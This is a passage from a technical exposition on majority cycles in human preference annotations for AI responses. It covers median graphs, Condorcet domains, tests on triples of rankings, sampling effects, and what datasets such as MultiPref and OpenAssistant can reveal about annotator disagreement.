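The formula also requires everyone to apply the same penalties, and annotators with the same favourite style to rank all the responses identically. The second requirement excludes the cycle on the star of responses, because the annotators in that cycle shared a favourite. The formula also depends on the tree, since Demange shows that distance-based preferences are not intermediate on any median graph that contains a square and at least one further vertex.

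When types consist of yes/no traits and form a cube, an edge joins types that differ in one trait. The edge argument then implies that, for each pair of responses, a single trait determines which one an annotator prefers. Annotators who weigh several considerations often violate this condition, as in the earlier square of responses, where they disagreed about whether length or the caveat mattered more.

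The condition holds if all annotators give length priority over caveats. Suppose a and b are short, c and d are long, and only b and d contain a caveat. The four possible rankings are then abcd, badc, cdab and dcba. An annotator's taste in length decides every pair of different lengths, and their taste for caveats decides the other two pairs. The same works for any number of yes/no attributes if all annotators rank the attributes in the same order of importance and each annotator's preferred value of an attribute doesn't depend on the other attributes. Annotation guidelines that fix the order of the criteria would push annotators towards such rankings, to the extent that people follow them. Demange leaves open whether intermediate preferences on cubes have interesting applications.

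### Why a guarantee requires a median graph

A Condorcet domain is a set of rankings that cannot produce a majority cycle, no matter how many annotators choose each ranking. Demange derived such a set from a median graph. Puppe and Slinko proved the converse for closed sets, meaning sets that contain the majority ranking of any odd number of annotators whose rankings come from the set.

The rankings acbd, abdc and bacd cannot produce a majority cycle, but none of them lies between the other two, so their ranking graph is a triangle, which is not a median graph. Their majority ranking is abcd, which differs from each of them by one swap. Adding abcd to the set turns the triangle into a star with abcd at the centre, which is a median graph.

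Adding a missing majority ranking to a Condorcet domain never makes a cycle possible. Suppose the domain contains abc and bca, and that n annotators with rankings from it, with n odd, have the majority ranking cab. Adding cab would allow a cycle, but the original set would already allow one. Add n holders of abc and n holders of bca to those n annotators. The 2n added annotators all rank b above c, so they outvote the original n on that pair. They split evenly on the other two pairs, so the original majority decides that a beats b and c beats a. The result is a cycle, which contradicts the assumption that the original set was a Condorcet domain. The same argument works with more than three responses, because any set of rankings that allows a cycle allows one among three responses.

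Any three rankings in a closed Condorcet domain have a majority ranking, which is their median and belongs to the domain. Puppe and Slinko complete the theorem by showing that the shortest paths between two rankings in the graph pass through exactly the rankings that lie between them, so medians of rankings are also medians in the graph. Every Condorcet domain is contained in a closed one, so Demange's condition is both necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that covers all groups of annotators.

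Puppe and Slinko also give a direct argument for why medians of three rankings are enough to guarantee a majority ranking for larger groups. Suppose a set of rankings contains the median of every three of its members, and an odd number of annotators each hold a ranking from the set. Any two majorities share an annotator, whose ranking agrees with both majority verdicts. Given three verdicts, the set therefore contains a ranking for each pair that agrees with both verdicts in the pair. Each verdict is supported by two of these three rankings, so their median agrees with all three verdicts. Repeating this step with more verdicts eventually gives a ranking that agrees with all of them, and that ranking is the majority relation. A cube of responses gives no such guarantee for larger groups.

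The shape of the ranking graph does not by itself guarantee a full majority ranking. The set {abc, cab, cba, bca} differs from the refusal example in one ranking, with cab in place of acb. Its graph is again a square, with abc and cba each joined to cab and bca. Yet the set contains abc, bca and cab, the rankings from the original majority cycle.

This square fails Demange's condition at the corner abc. That ranking lies on a shortest path from cab to bca, but it is not intermediate between them, because both put c above a and abc does not. A developer who finds that the ranking graph is a median graph must therefore also check that the rankings along its shortest paths are intermediate. Puppe and Slinko show that this check is unnecessary when every edge represents a single swap of adjacent responses. Their result does not cover this square, because the edges from abc to cab and to bca take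 two swaps each.

Their second theorem shows that every finite median graph is the ranking graph of some closed Condorcet domain, with no more responses than the graph has vertices. The construction builds the graph in stages from a single vertex, which a theorem by Henry Martyn Mulder shows is always possible. Each stage covers the current graph with two overlapping parts, splits the overlap into two copies, and joins matching vertices with edges. It also adds a near-copy of an existing response to the rankings, just below the original in one part and just above it in the other. No annotator ranks a third response between the two, so they can't both belong to a cycle of three.

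The refusal example takes two stages, starting from a alone. Adding b next to a gives ab and ba, and adding c next to b then gives abc, acb, bca and cba. But some graphs need many responses. *Generalizing the Single-Crossing Property on Lines and Trees to Intermediate Preferences* proves that a star with k different rankings requires at least k responses, so a star on four responses can have at most three branches.

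The permitted rankings also become a small share of all rankings as the number of responses grows. Puppe and Slinko report the maximum size of a Condorcet domain for small numbers of responses.

| Responses | All rankings | Largest Condorcet domain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 4 | 24 | 9 | 38% |
| 5 | 120 | 20 | 17% |
| 6 | 720 | 45 | 6% |
| 7 | 5,040 | 100 | 2% |
| 8 | 40,320 | 224 | 0.6% |

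The star of four responses permitted 12 rankings and guaranteed a Condorcet winner, but it cannot guarantee a full majority ranking, because no set of more than 9 rankings of four responses can.

These limits apply to guarantees for every possible group, but a particular group may produce a consistent majority without any such structure. If annotators hold only the rankings abc, bca and cab, an odd number of annotators produces a cycle exactly when no ranking is held by more than half of them. With five annotators, a 3–1–1 split gives a majority ranking and a 2–2–1 split gives a cycle. A consistent majority on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the annotators' rankings form a median graph, and the absence of a median graph does not show that the majority cycles.

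### Annotators in a line

The simplest ranking graph is a path. Rankings on a path are single-crossing, which means that for every pair of responses, the annotators who prefer one are all at one end of the path and those who prefer the other are all at the opposite end. In the ibuprofen example, where a is direct, b detailed and c cautious, the path could run from the least to the most cautious annotator, with the rankings abc, acb, cab and cba. As caution increases, c overtakes b, then c overtakes a, and finally b overtakes a, so each pair switches only once.

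The majority ranking is then the middle annotator's ranking. On any pair of responses, the middle annotator agrees with everyone on at least one side, and together they form a majority. If one of five annotators ranks the responses abc, one acb, two cab and one cba, the third in line has the ranking cab, which is also the majority ranking.

Elkind and colleagues contrast single-crossing rankings with single-peaked rankings on a line of responses, where the middle annotator can change from one round to the next. Under single-crossing, the order of the annotators is the same for every pair of responses, so the middle annotator stays the same.

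Other median graphs guarantee a majority ranking, but not that any annotator holds it. The conference version of Puppe and Slinko's paper points this out about Demange's theorem. On the star, annotators with the rankings acbd, abdc and bacd produce the majority ranking abcd, which is permitted but which none of them holds.

Puppe and Slinko show that every odd group of annotators includes someone who holds the majority ranking if and only if the allowed rankings are single-crossing or form a closed Condorcet domain of four rankings whose graph is a square. If a ranking has three neighbours in the graph, three annotators who each hold a different neighbour have that ranking as their median, but none of them holds it. The graph must therefore be a path or a ring, and a square is the only ring that is a median graph. The square works because two majorities always overlap, so in the refusal example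 at least one annotator gives the majority's answer to both questions.

A developer who can identify such an annotator could use that person's ranking as the majority's verdict. But single-crossing limits annotators to at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 different rankings of m responses, because each change of ranking along the line must reverse at least one pair and no pair can reverse twice. The limit is 7 of the 24 possible rankings for four responses, and 29 of 40,320 for eight.

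*Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (2026) classes single-crossing sets as Condorcet domains, but sets that are single-peaked on a tree as only weak Condorcet domains. With four responses, the 12 rankings that are single-peaked on a star allow more disagreement than a single-crossing line, but they guarantee only a majority winner, not a full majority ranking.

### Strict rankings and ties

With strict rankings, every pair of responses divides the types into two groups, and one group always has a majority if the number of annotators is odd. Indifference creates a third group. Demange considers three types in a line. The first prefers x to y, the middle one is indifferent, and the last prefers y to x. If two annotators have the first type, two the middle type and one the last, then x wins by 2–1. The median type is the middle one, which is indifferent, so the majority relation differs from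 the median type's ranking.

Demange proves that, on a tree of types, if the majority prefers x to y, the median type never prefers y to x. So if the median type has a single favourite response, no other response beats it in a majority vote. The result requires a stronger version of the intermediate condition. If one type prefers x to y and another either agrees or is indifferent, every type between them must strictly prefer x to y.

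Indifference can also prevent a majority ranking without causing a cycle. Puppe and Slinko give an example with three annotators, whose rankings are (ab)c, a(bc) and cba, written here with brackets around tied responses. The majority prefers a to c by 2–1, but a ties with b and b ties with c. As in the earlier profile of two annotators, these ties cannot mean equality, because a would then equal c. An odd number of annotators therefore no longer rules out majority ties when annotators can be indifferent. None of the three puts b below both a and c, so indifference can also undo the guarantee for responses arranged on a line.

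Closed Condorcet domains form median graphs. *Coxeter Condorcet domains* (2026) extends this theorem to a more general class of domains, which can accommodate votes with unavoidable ties.

An annotation interface could instead force a choice on every pair, but the recorded rankings may then fall outside the permitted set. In the refusal example, an annotator who puts the refusal last and likes both answers equally will be recorded as either bca or cba, and both are permitted. An annotator who thinks the refusal and answer b are equally good, and c is worse, may be recorded as abc or bac. The ranking bac puts the refusal in the middle, which makes a majority cycle possible again.

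## Checking a set of annotations for the structure

A developer can find out whether the majority cycles among a prompt's annotators by counting their votes on each pair of responses. A further test shows whether other groups of people with the same rankings could produce a cycle. The developer checks three responses at a time, and the rankings pass exactly when they belong to a median graph of the kind described above. The test is easy to run, but small groups of annotators often return the wrong majority, and large groups almost always include a ranking that makes the test fail. The developer cannot run the test if each annotator compares only one pair.

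### From comparisons to a majority

An odd number of annotators should each compare every pair of responses to the prompt. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs for m responses, so four responses give six pairs and eight give 28.

Elkind and colleagues describe methods that need fewer comparisons. Sorting m responses into a ranking takes roughly m log m comparisons. If preferences are single-peaked on a known line, m − 1 are enough. The annotator compares the responses at the two ends of the line, ranks the less preferred one last, and repeats this with the remaining responses, filling the ranking from the bottom up. But these methods assume what the developer wants to check. Sorting skips the comparisons in which annotators might contradict themselves, and the second method returns a single-peaked ranking even if the annotator's preferences are not single-peaked.

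The next step is to look for personal cycles, in which one annotator prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. If w is the number of comparisons a response wins, an annotator's number of three-response cycles is

m(m − 1)(m − 2)/6 − the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all responses.

The first term counts all the triples. The second counts the ones without a cycle, because in each of these exactly one response beats the other two. An annotator with a consistent ranking of four responses has 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, which gives 4 − (3 + 1) = 0 cycles.

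An annotator who compares three responses at random produces a cycle 25% of the time. *Transitivity in health utility measurement* reports an experiment with three options in which 6.1% of subjects had a cycle in the first series of choices and 8.1% in the second. The absence of cycles is weak evidence that an annotator was careful, because random answers to the six comparisons among four responses form a ranking 37.5% of the time (24 of 64 possible sets of answers).

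It makes sense to repeat the comparisons in a personal cycle before excluding anyone, since the cycle may be a slip or a sign of indifference. Strict screening can also exclude many people. *Value Propositions of Public Adult Hearing Rehabilitation in Denmark* fitted its preference scales to the 66 of 173 respondents who had few enough cycles. Annotators whose cycles persist can still vote on each pair, but they have no ranking to use in the later test. If the developer drops one of them, the number of annotators becomes even, so it helps to recruit a spare.

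Suppose a user asks for help with a bug in a program. Responses a and b supply corrected code, and b adds comments to it. Responses c and d only explain the error, c briefly and d at length. Five annotators, none of whom has a personal cycle, vote as follows.

| Pair | 1 (abdc) | 2 (bacd) | 3 (cdab) | 4 (abdc) | 5 (bcad) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | a | b | a | a | b | a beats b, 3–2 |
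| a or c | a | a | c | a | c | a beats c, 3–2 |
| a or d | a | a | d | a | a | a beats d, 4–1 |
| b or c | b | b | c | b | b | b beats c, 4–1 |
| b or d | b | b | d | b | b | b beats d, 4–1 |
| c or d | d | c | c | d | c | c beats d, 3–2 |

The formula for personal cycles also works for majority verdicts. Here a has three wins, b two, c one and d none, so there is no cycle and the majority ranking is abcd.

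When there are no ties, it is enough to look for cycles of three responses, because some three responses in any longer cycle also form a cycle. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a. If c beats a, then a, b and c form a cycle. Otherwise a beats c, and a, c and d form one. The same step shortens any cycle of more than three responses.

This argument fails if ties are possible. Suppose four annotators rank four responses abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc. Then a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, each by 3–1. Since a ties with c and b ties with d, the majorities form a cycle of four but no cycle of three.

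### Whether another group could cycle

The majority in the example is consistent only because of how many annotators hold each ranking. Annotators 1, 3 and 5 rank responses a, b and c in the orders abc, cab and bca. If they had been the only annotators, a would have beaten b, b would have beaten c and c would have beaten a, each by 2–1.

In 1965 Benjamin Ward proposed a condition that rules out this pattern. Under it, no three responses x, y and z may appear in the order xyz in one ranking, yzx in another and zxy in a third, even with other responses between them. Puppe and Slinko list the condition among several equivalent definitions of a Condorcet domain.

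Suppose the majority votes form a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Any two majorities share an annotator, so the annotations must include all three orders xyz, yzx and zxy. One annotator with each order is enough to produce the cycle, as in the ibuprofen profile.

For three responses, the six possible rankings split into two groups that each form the pattern:

- abc, bca and cab
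- acb, cba and bac

A Condorcet domain must leave out at least one ranking from each group, so it can contain at most four of the six. Each of the nine ways to leave out one ranking from each group keeps one response out of one position. For example, a never comes first without abc and acb, b is never in the middle without abc and cba, and c never comes last without abc and bac.

Amartya Sen's 1966 condition of value restriction describes the same sets in terms of positions. In every triple, at least one response must never be ranked first, never be ranked in the middle or never be ranked last among the three. Both of the main examples so far meet this condition. On a line, the response between two others never comes last, and in the other example, the refusal never came between the two helpful answers.

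For the five annotators, the test gives these results.

| Triple | Orders among the five annotators | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | abc, bac, cab, bca | fails: each response takes every position |
| a, b, d | abd, bad, dab | passes: a is never last |
| a, c, d | adc, acd, cda, cad | passes: d is never first |
| b, c, d | bdc, bcd, cdb | passes: d is never first |

The work grows with the number of triples times the number of annotators. Eight responses have 56 triples, so with 25 annotators a computer has to look up 1,400 short orders, which it does almost instantly.

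Elkind and colleagues list even faster tests for narrower structures. Recognising rankings that are single-peaked on a line takes time proportional to the number of annotators times the number of responses, and recognising single-crossing rankings takes slightly longer. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) speeds up the single-crossing test. It also shows how to find a small forbidden pattern in the same time when the test fails, so the developer knows which annotators and responses to look at.

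### Finding the questions that divide the annotators

Without annotator 5, the rankings in the example are abdc, bacd and cdab, and they pass the test on every triple. Like the earlier triangle of rankings, they do not yet form a median graph, because their median is not among them.

To complete the graph, the developer finds the majority ranking of each group of three rankings, adds it if it is missing, and repeats this until no new rankings appear. As shown earlier, these additions never make a cycle possible. Here the only missing ranking is abcd, which has an edge to each of the other three once it is added.

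*Generalizing the Single-Crossing Property on Lines and Trees to Intermediate Preferences* gives a polynomial-time procedure that builds the graph and checks whether it is a median graph with intermediate rankings. The procedure uses only the rankings it receives, so it would reject the original three. The developer should therefore add the missing medians before running it.

The pairs that switch along each edge show what the annotators disagree about.

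| Edge | Pairs that switch | Question |
|---|---|---|
| abcd to bacd | a and b | Should the code have comments? |
| abcd to abdc | c and d | Should the explanation be long? |
| abcd to cdab | a and c, a and d, b and c, b and d | Is an explanation better than corrected code? |

The same paper proves that if two edges share one switching pair, they share all of them. Each distinct list of pairs therefore corresponds to one yes/no question.

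The developer can also find the questions in the table of votes, because pairs belong to the same question when they divide the annotators in the same way. Among the first four annotators, number 3 disagrees with the other three on each of the four pairs in the last row. Such a match can be a coincidence when there are few annotators, since four people can split into two camps in only seven ways. The developer also has to read the responses to decide what the question is.

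Annotator 5 does not fit these questions. This annotator ranks commented code first, then the brief explanation, then code without comments, and the long explanation last. That is a reasonable ranking for someone who wants a little explanation, but no single answer to "code or explanation?" matches it on all four pairs.

### Too few annotators and too many

Suppose 55% of a population prefers response a to response b. A majority of five randomly chosen annotators prefers a only about 59% of the time. This rises to about 69% with 25 annotators and 84% with 101, and reaching 95% requires about 270 annotators.

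Such errors can create cycles. Suppose 55% of the population holds abc, 25% bca and 20% cab. The population's majority ranking is abc, but a group of five produces a cycle whenever no three members share a ranking, which happens about 25% of the time. Sampling can also hide a cycle. If the shares are 45%, 30% and 25%, the population's majority cycles, yet about 67% of groups of five return a consistent ranking.

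If five annotators each have a consistent ranking but their majority verdicts on three responses form a cycle, at least two of those verdicts were 3–2. Each annotator can agree with at most two of the three verdicts, so the verdicts have at most ten votes between them, and each needs at least three. A 3–2 verdict is weak evidence, because five people drawn from an evenly split population divide 3–2 in one direction or the other 62.5% of the time. A developer should ask more annotators to compare the three responses before acting on such a cycle.

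More annotators make the majority more reliable, but they also make the test on triples harder to pass. Suppose 60% of the population holds the ranking abc, 39% cab and 1% bca. The majority ranking is abc. A group of five includes someone who holds bca about 5% of the time, and a group of 300 does about 95% of the time, so the larger group almost certainly contains the full forbidden pattern. If every ranking has some chance of appearing, even if only through carelessness, a large enough group will almost certainly fail the test.

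Small groups have the opposite problem, because they often pass by chance. If annotators choose at random among the six rankings of three responses, a group of five passes the test 68% of the time and a group of fifteen only 2% of the time. A pass from five people is therefore weak evidence about the population, and so is a failure from 300.

### How far the rankings are from passing

One unusual annotator can make the test fail, so measuring how far the rankings are from passing is more informative. In *Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?*, Bredereck, Chen and Woeginger (2015) measure this as the smallest number of annotators, or of responses, that must be removed for the rankings to pass. They call the voters who spoil the structure "mavericks".

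In the bug example, removing one annotator is enough, either 3 or 5. Removing a, b or c also works. The count therefore measures how far the annotations are from having the structure, but it doesn't show which annotator or response is at fault. A developer who deletes annotator 5 to pass the test discards a sensible opinion.

Finding the smallest removal is harder for some structures than for others. Bredereck and colleagues combine their own results with earlier ones by Erdélyi and others.

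| Structure | Fewest annotators | Fewest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Value restriction | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Single-peaked on a line | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Single-crossing | polynomial time | NP-complete |

Nobody knows a method that solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Elkind and colleagues point out that the two easy cases both involve removing whatever the preference structure puts in order, which is the responses for single-peaked preferences and the annotators for single-crossing preferences.

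For value restriction, the developer can quickly approximate the smallest number of annotators to remove. Whenever three annotators form the forbidden pattern, at least one of them must be removed, so the developer can remove all three and repeat until no such pattern is left. This removes at most three times as many annotators as necessary, and the same method works for responses. For a single prompt, the developer can usually find the exact minimum too. With 15 annotators, there are only 575 ways to remove one, two or three of them.

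Elkind and colleagues also describe a finer measure, the number of swaps of adjacent responses needed to reach the structure. In the example, one swap is enough: exchanging c and a in annotator 5's ranking, which turns bcad into bacd. Finding the smallest number of swaps is NP-complete for single-peaked and for single-crossing preferences. In 2022, the complexity for other structures, including value restriction, was still open.

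A small distance is useful if the majorities are large. Suppose the remaining rankings pass the test after the developer removes k annotators, and every verdict among them has a margin of more than k votes. Putting the k annotators back can't reverse any verdict, so the whole group has the same majority ranking. The bug example does not meet this condition because c and d tie 2–2 without annotator 5, so the annotator who breaks the structure also decides that pair.

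If there are too many annotators to collect everyone's ranking, the developer has to estimate the distance from a sample. Dey, Nath and Shakya (2019) show in *Testing Preferential Domains using Sampling* that a small sample can't determine the distance exactly, because distinguishing one outlier from two takes a sample proportional in size to the whole population.

A less exact question is much easier to answer. A sample of annotators is enough to tell whether the developer would have to remove at most 5% of annotators or at least 10%, and the sample does not need to grow with the population. However, the bound on sample size that Dey and colleagues prove for single-peaked preferences grows quickly with the number of responses. Sampling does not help in the same way when the developer removes responses instead, because one rare annotator can break the structure for many responses at once,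 and a small sample will probably miss that person.

### What one annotator per pair leaves out

All of these checks need several comparisons from the same person. If each annotator compares only one pair, the developer learns what share of people prefer each response in a pair, but not how any individual ranks the responses. Two populations with the same shares can differ in whether a cycle is possible.

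| Population of six | a over b | b over c | a over c | Can a group cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc (four people), cba (two) | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | no |
| abc (two people), acb, bac, bca, cab | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | yes |

The first population has only two rankings, so it can't contain the forbidden pattern, which requires three. The second does contain it, in the rankings abc, bca and cab. The two populations look identical no matter how many single comparisons the developer collects.

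If enough people judge each pair, the shares can still show that the majority preference contains a cycle, which means the forbidden pattern is present. If there is no cycle, the shares usually aren't enough to tell whether the pattern is present.

The problem is worse if each pair has only one answer in total. When three different people, chosen at random from either population, each judge one of the three pairs, their answers form a cycle about 27% of the time. This happens even in the first population, where no group of annotators could produce a majority cycle.

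The usual methods also cannot recover the strength of disagreement from such data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) considers the variance, across annotators, of the difference in reward between two responses. It proves that no M-estimator (a method that fits a model by minimising an average loss, as standard reward training does) can estimate this variance consistently without information about who gave which answer.

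Even the answers for a single pair are ambiguous. If they split 50–50, half the annotators may firmly prefer a and half b, everyone may waver between the two, or everyone may be indifferent and pick one only because the interface requires a choice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases.

Asking the same person twice shows how much of the disagreement is lasting. Suppose half the annotators choose a 90% of the time and the other half choose b 90% of the time. Two different people then disagree 50% of the time, but two answers from the same person disagree only 18% of the time. The 32-point gap comes from lasting differences between people, and it would be zero if all the disagreement came from people wavering. This assumes that the second answer is a fresh judgment. Annotators who remember and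 repeat their first answer will seem more settled than they are.

Repeating a question does not distinguish wavering from indifference, so Saravanan and colleagues also let annotators decline to choose. In their simulations, a rule that used only anonymous forced choices did little better than chance at distinguishing noise, lasting disagreement and widespread indifference. Only combining repeated questions with the option to decline reliably identified all three.

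*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats decisions about how annotators compare responses as a form of "ballot design". The test on triples requires the developer to record which annotator gave each answer and to have the same annotator judge all three pairs in a triple. It also needs strict orders, so annotators who report no preference should still say which response they would pick if they had to.

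If five annotators each judge all six pairs of four responses, they make 30 comparisons, while collecting one answer per pair takes only six. A developer could collect the full comparisons for a sample of prompts and one answer per pair for the rest. If that is still too expensive, each annotator could judge only the three pairs in one triple. This is enough to look for Ward's pattern, but the developer needs complete rankings to add the missing medians and locate the majority ranking in the graph.

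## How real annotators disagree, and how often majorities cycle

Annotators often disagree about model responses, and often about several qualities at once, which can produce majority cycles. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often annotators' majorities cycle on individual prompts. Researchers have counted cycles in national elections and found that they almost never occur, but in random models a cycle becomes nearly certain as the number of responses grows.

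### What random rankings predict

In the simplest random model, which social choice theorists call impartial culture, each annotator picks one of the possible rankings with equal probability. Three annotators can then rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely ways. The majority cycles when the annotators hold one each of abc, bca and cab, or one each of acb, cba and bac. Each set can be assigned to the three annotators in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations cycle, or 1 in 18. The chance rises to 5 in 72 with five annotators and approaches about 8.8% as the group grows.

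Adding responses makes a bigger difference. Thirty responses can be split into ten triples that share no responses, and a random ranking orders each of these triples independently of the others. Three annotators avoid a cycle in all ten with probability (17/18)^10, or about 56%. Their chance of a cycle is therefore at least 43%, and higher once the other 4,050 triples are included. With 300 responses, the same calculation gives at least 99.7%.

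Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove a similar result for a broader model, in which some responses can be better than others. They assume the following:

- Each annotator has a strict ranking of all n responses.
- There are at least three annotators, who draw their rankings independently from the same distribution.
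- Each response has a positive weight. An annotator picks the top response with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. This is the Luce model.
- All weights stay between two fixed positive numbers, however many responses there are.

The probability of a majority cycle is then at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where the positive constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the number of annotators and the limits on the weights, but not on n. For an odd number of annotators, the bound follows from the argument about separate triples, because the Luce model also orders triples independently if they share no response, and the limits on the weights give each triple some minimum chance of a cycle.

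A Condorcet winner also becomes unlikely. With three annotators, the probability that one exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of responses, so generating four times as many responses roughly halves it.

These cycles come from the small number of annotators, and the population they are drawn from can still have a consistent majority. Under the Luce model, an annotator prefers a response with weight v to one with weight w with probability v/(v + w). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the logarithm of the weight as the reward. The majority of the population prefers the response with the larger weight, so its preferences form a ranking whenever the weights differ. If a, b and c have weights 3, 2 and 1, then 60% of the population prefers a to b, 67% prefers b to c and 75% prefers a to c. Three annotators from this population still produce a cycle 1 time in 30,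 but 101 annotators do so less than 1 time in 1,000. The theorem fixes the number of annotators and adds responses, but a developer with only a few responses can make cycles rarer by adding annotators.

The model also excludes the median structure. Because every weight is positive, every ranking has some chance of appearing, including abc, bca and cab. No Condorcet domain contains all three, even if one of them is rare. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the guarantee from median graphs, which doesn't apply to the annotators it describes. Only data can show whether the guarantee applies to real annotators.

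### Data from several people judging the same responses

Counting majority cycles requires at least three responses to a prompt and several people who compare all of them. Few datasets have both. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) analyses two datasets of response pairs, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and *TaP* (2025) reports agreement on a sample of 300 more pairs. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) introduces Community Alignment, which has 3,603 annotators from five countries, and compares it with PRISM, which has 1,500. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes a dataset with full rankings. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians which responses they found acceptable.

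| Dataset | People per prompt | What each person does | Can it show a majority cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 | picks the better of two responses, or a tie | no, only two responses |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 | scores two responses from 1 to 5 | no, only two responses |
| *TaP* sample | several | picks the better of two responses, or a tie | no, only two responses |
| PRISM | 1 | compares responses from several models | no, only one person |
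| Community Alignment | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts | picks a favourite out of four | no, the order of the other three is unknown |
| OpenAssistant | several | ranks all the replies | yes, from the individual rankings |
| Malaysian study | 3 | accepts or rejects each of three responses | no, such answers cannot cycle |

OpenAssistant comes closest to providing the data needed to count majority cycles. Its developers merge the individual rankings with a voting rule that returns a ranking even when the majority cycles, so anyone looking for cycles has to use the original individual rankings.

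In Community Alignment, a response that more than half of the annotators choose must be the Condorcet winner. If there is no such response, the annotators' first choices alone don't determine whether a Condorcet winner exists. Suppose four of ten annotators choose a, three choose b and three choose c. If these groups' rankings are abc, bca and cab, the majority cycles. If they are abc, bac and cba, b beats both a and c.

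The Malaysian study shows that the form of the question also matters. When people only accept or reject responses, x beats y exactly when more people accept x than y, so responses can tie but majorities cannot cycle. On 85 of the 107 prompts, two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three participants. One of the three response positions came top on only 14 prompts, yet a majority accepted it on 73. If asked for a ranking, annotators like these would have to order responses that most of them find acceptable, and a cycle among those responses might matter little to them.

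### How often two annotators agree

In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators disagree about which response is better and at least one of them has more than a slight preference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It is 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Agreement in the *TaP* sample was close to 80%, above the more usual 60–75%.

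An agreement rate gives only limited information about cycles. Each annotator can agree with at most two of the three verdicts in a cycle, so at least one verdict has the support of two-thirds of the annotators or fewer. If a pair divides people exactly two to one, two randomly chosen people agree about it 56% of the time. Agreement of 60–75% on every pair would therefore rule out cycles, but the published rates are averages. If people nearly all agree about most pairs and divide evenly over the rest, the evenly divided pairs can still form cycles.

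The measured rate of disagreement also depends on which responses annotators see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide differences over whether a response should reflect traditional or secular values, and whether it should stress security or self-expression. The 21 language models they tested leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression. In 60–80% of cases, a model's four responses to a prompt included none that reflected traditional values or none that stressed security. Annotators who see only such responses cannot show that they disagree about these values, so existing datasets probably understate how much people differ.

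Asking one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the share of response sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%. A developer who prompts this way will learn more about annotators, but will probably also find more disagreement and more possible cycles.

### Which disagreements can cause a cycle

Zhang, Wang and colleagues read a sample of the pairs that divided annotators and recorded the causes.

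| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
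| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement, but it doesn't make majorities cycle if it is the only cause and preferences over it are single-peaked. The same is true of technical level. A dispute about whether to refuse doesn't cause a cycle if every annotator ranks the refusal either first or last. Disagreement over several independent yes/no questions doesn't cause one either if all annotators rank the questions in the same order of importance.

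Most disputes probably have more than one cause. The percentages in each column add up to about 160%, so the average disputed pair had about 1.6 causes. One annotator may prefer a response because it is shorter, while a second annotator prefers the other one because it has headings. If annotators weigh length and format differently, their majority votes can cycle even when each annotator has simple preferences about both, as in the square of responses.

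Three judges can produce a cycle if each cares about a different quality. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found a real case when they compared language models on a set of logic questions. GPT-4 was the most accurate, followed by Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers, followed by GPT-4 and Qwen1.5. If one judge cared only about accuracy, another only about speed and the third only about brevity, they would prefer GPT-4 to Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 to GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, each by 2–1.

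If only some annotators notice an error, it can break a structure that would otherwise hold. Suppose responses a, b and c run from shortest to longest, and b contains a subtle mistake. Two annotators miss it and rank the responses abc and bca, which both fit the ordering by length. A third notices it, puts b last and ranks them cab, which doesn't fit. The majority now cycles. If all three had noticed the mistake, they would all have ranked b last, and no cycle could have occurred.

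Ambiguous prompts have a similar effect, because annotators read them as different questions. Chua and colleagues give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. The answer is 1957 for the Federation of Malaya and 1963 for the formation of Malaysia. Suppose response a gives 1957, b gives both years and c gives 1963. Someone thinking of Malaya might rank them abc. Someone who wants both years, but otherwise prefers 1963, would rank them bca. A third person may think of 1963 and find the answer with both years evasive, which gives cab. Each ranking is reasonable, but together they produce a cycle.

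Carelessness also destroys the median structure, but when annotators share an order and make random mistakes, cycles occur mainly in small groups, as with the weights 3, 2 and 1. The cycles in the three examples above would remain if the developer recruited hundreds more people who divided in the same way. A cycle that persists with many more annotators probably reflects what people want.

### Cycles in one AI judge's choices

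A personal cycle, meaning a cycle in one judge's choices, does not imply a majority cycle, or vice versa. The ibuprofen profile has a majority cycle although no annotator has a personal one. Conversely, suppose one judge prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, a second has the opposite preference on every pair, and a third ranks the responses abc. The first two judges have personal cycles, but the majority ranking is abc.

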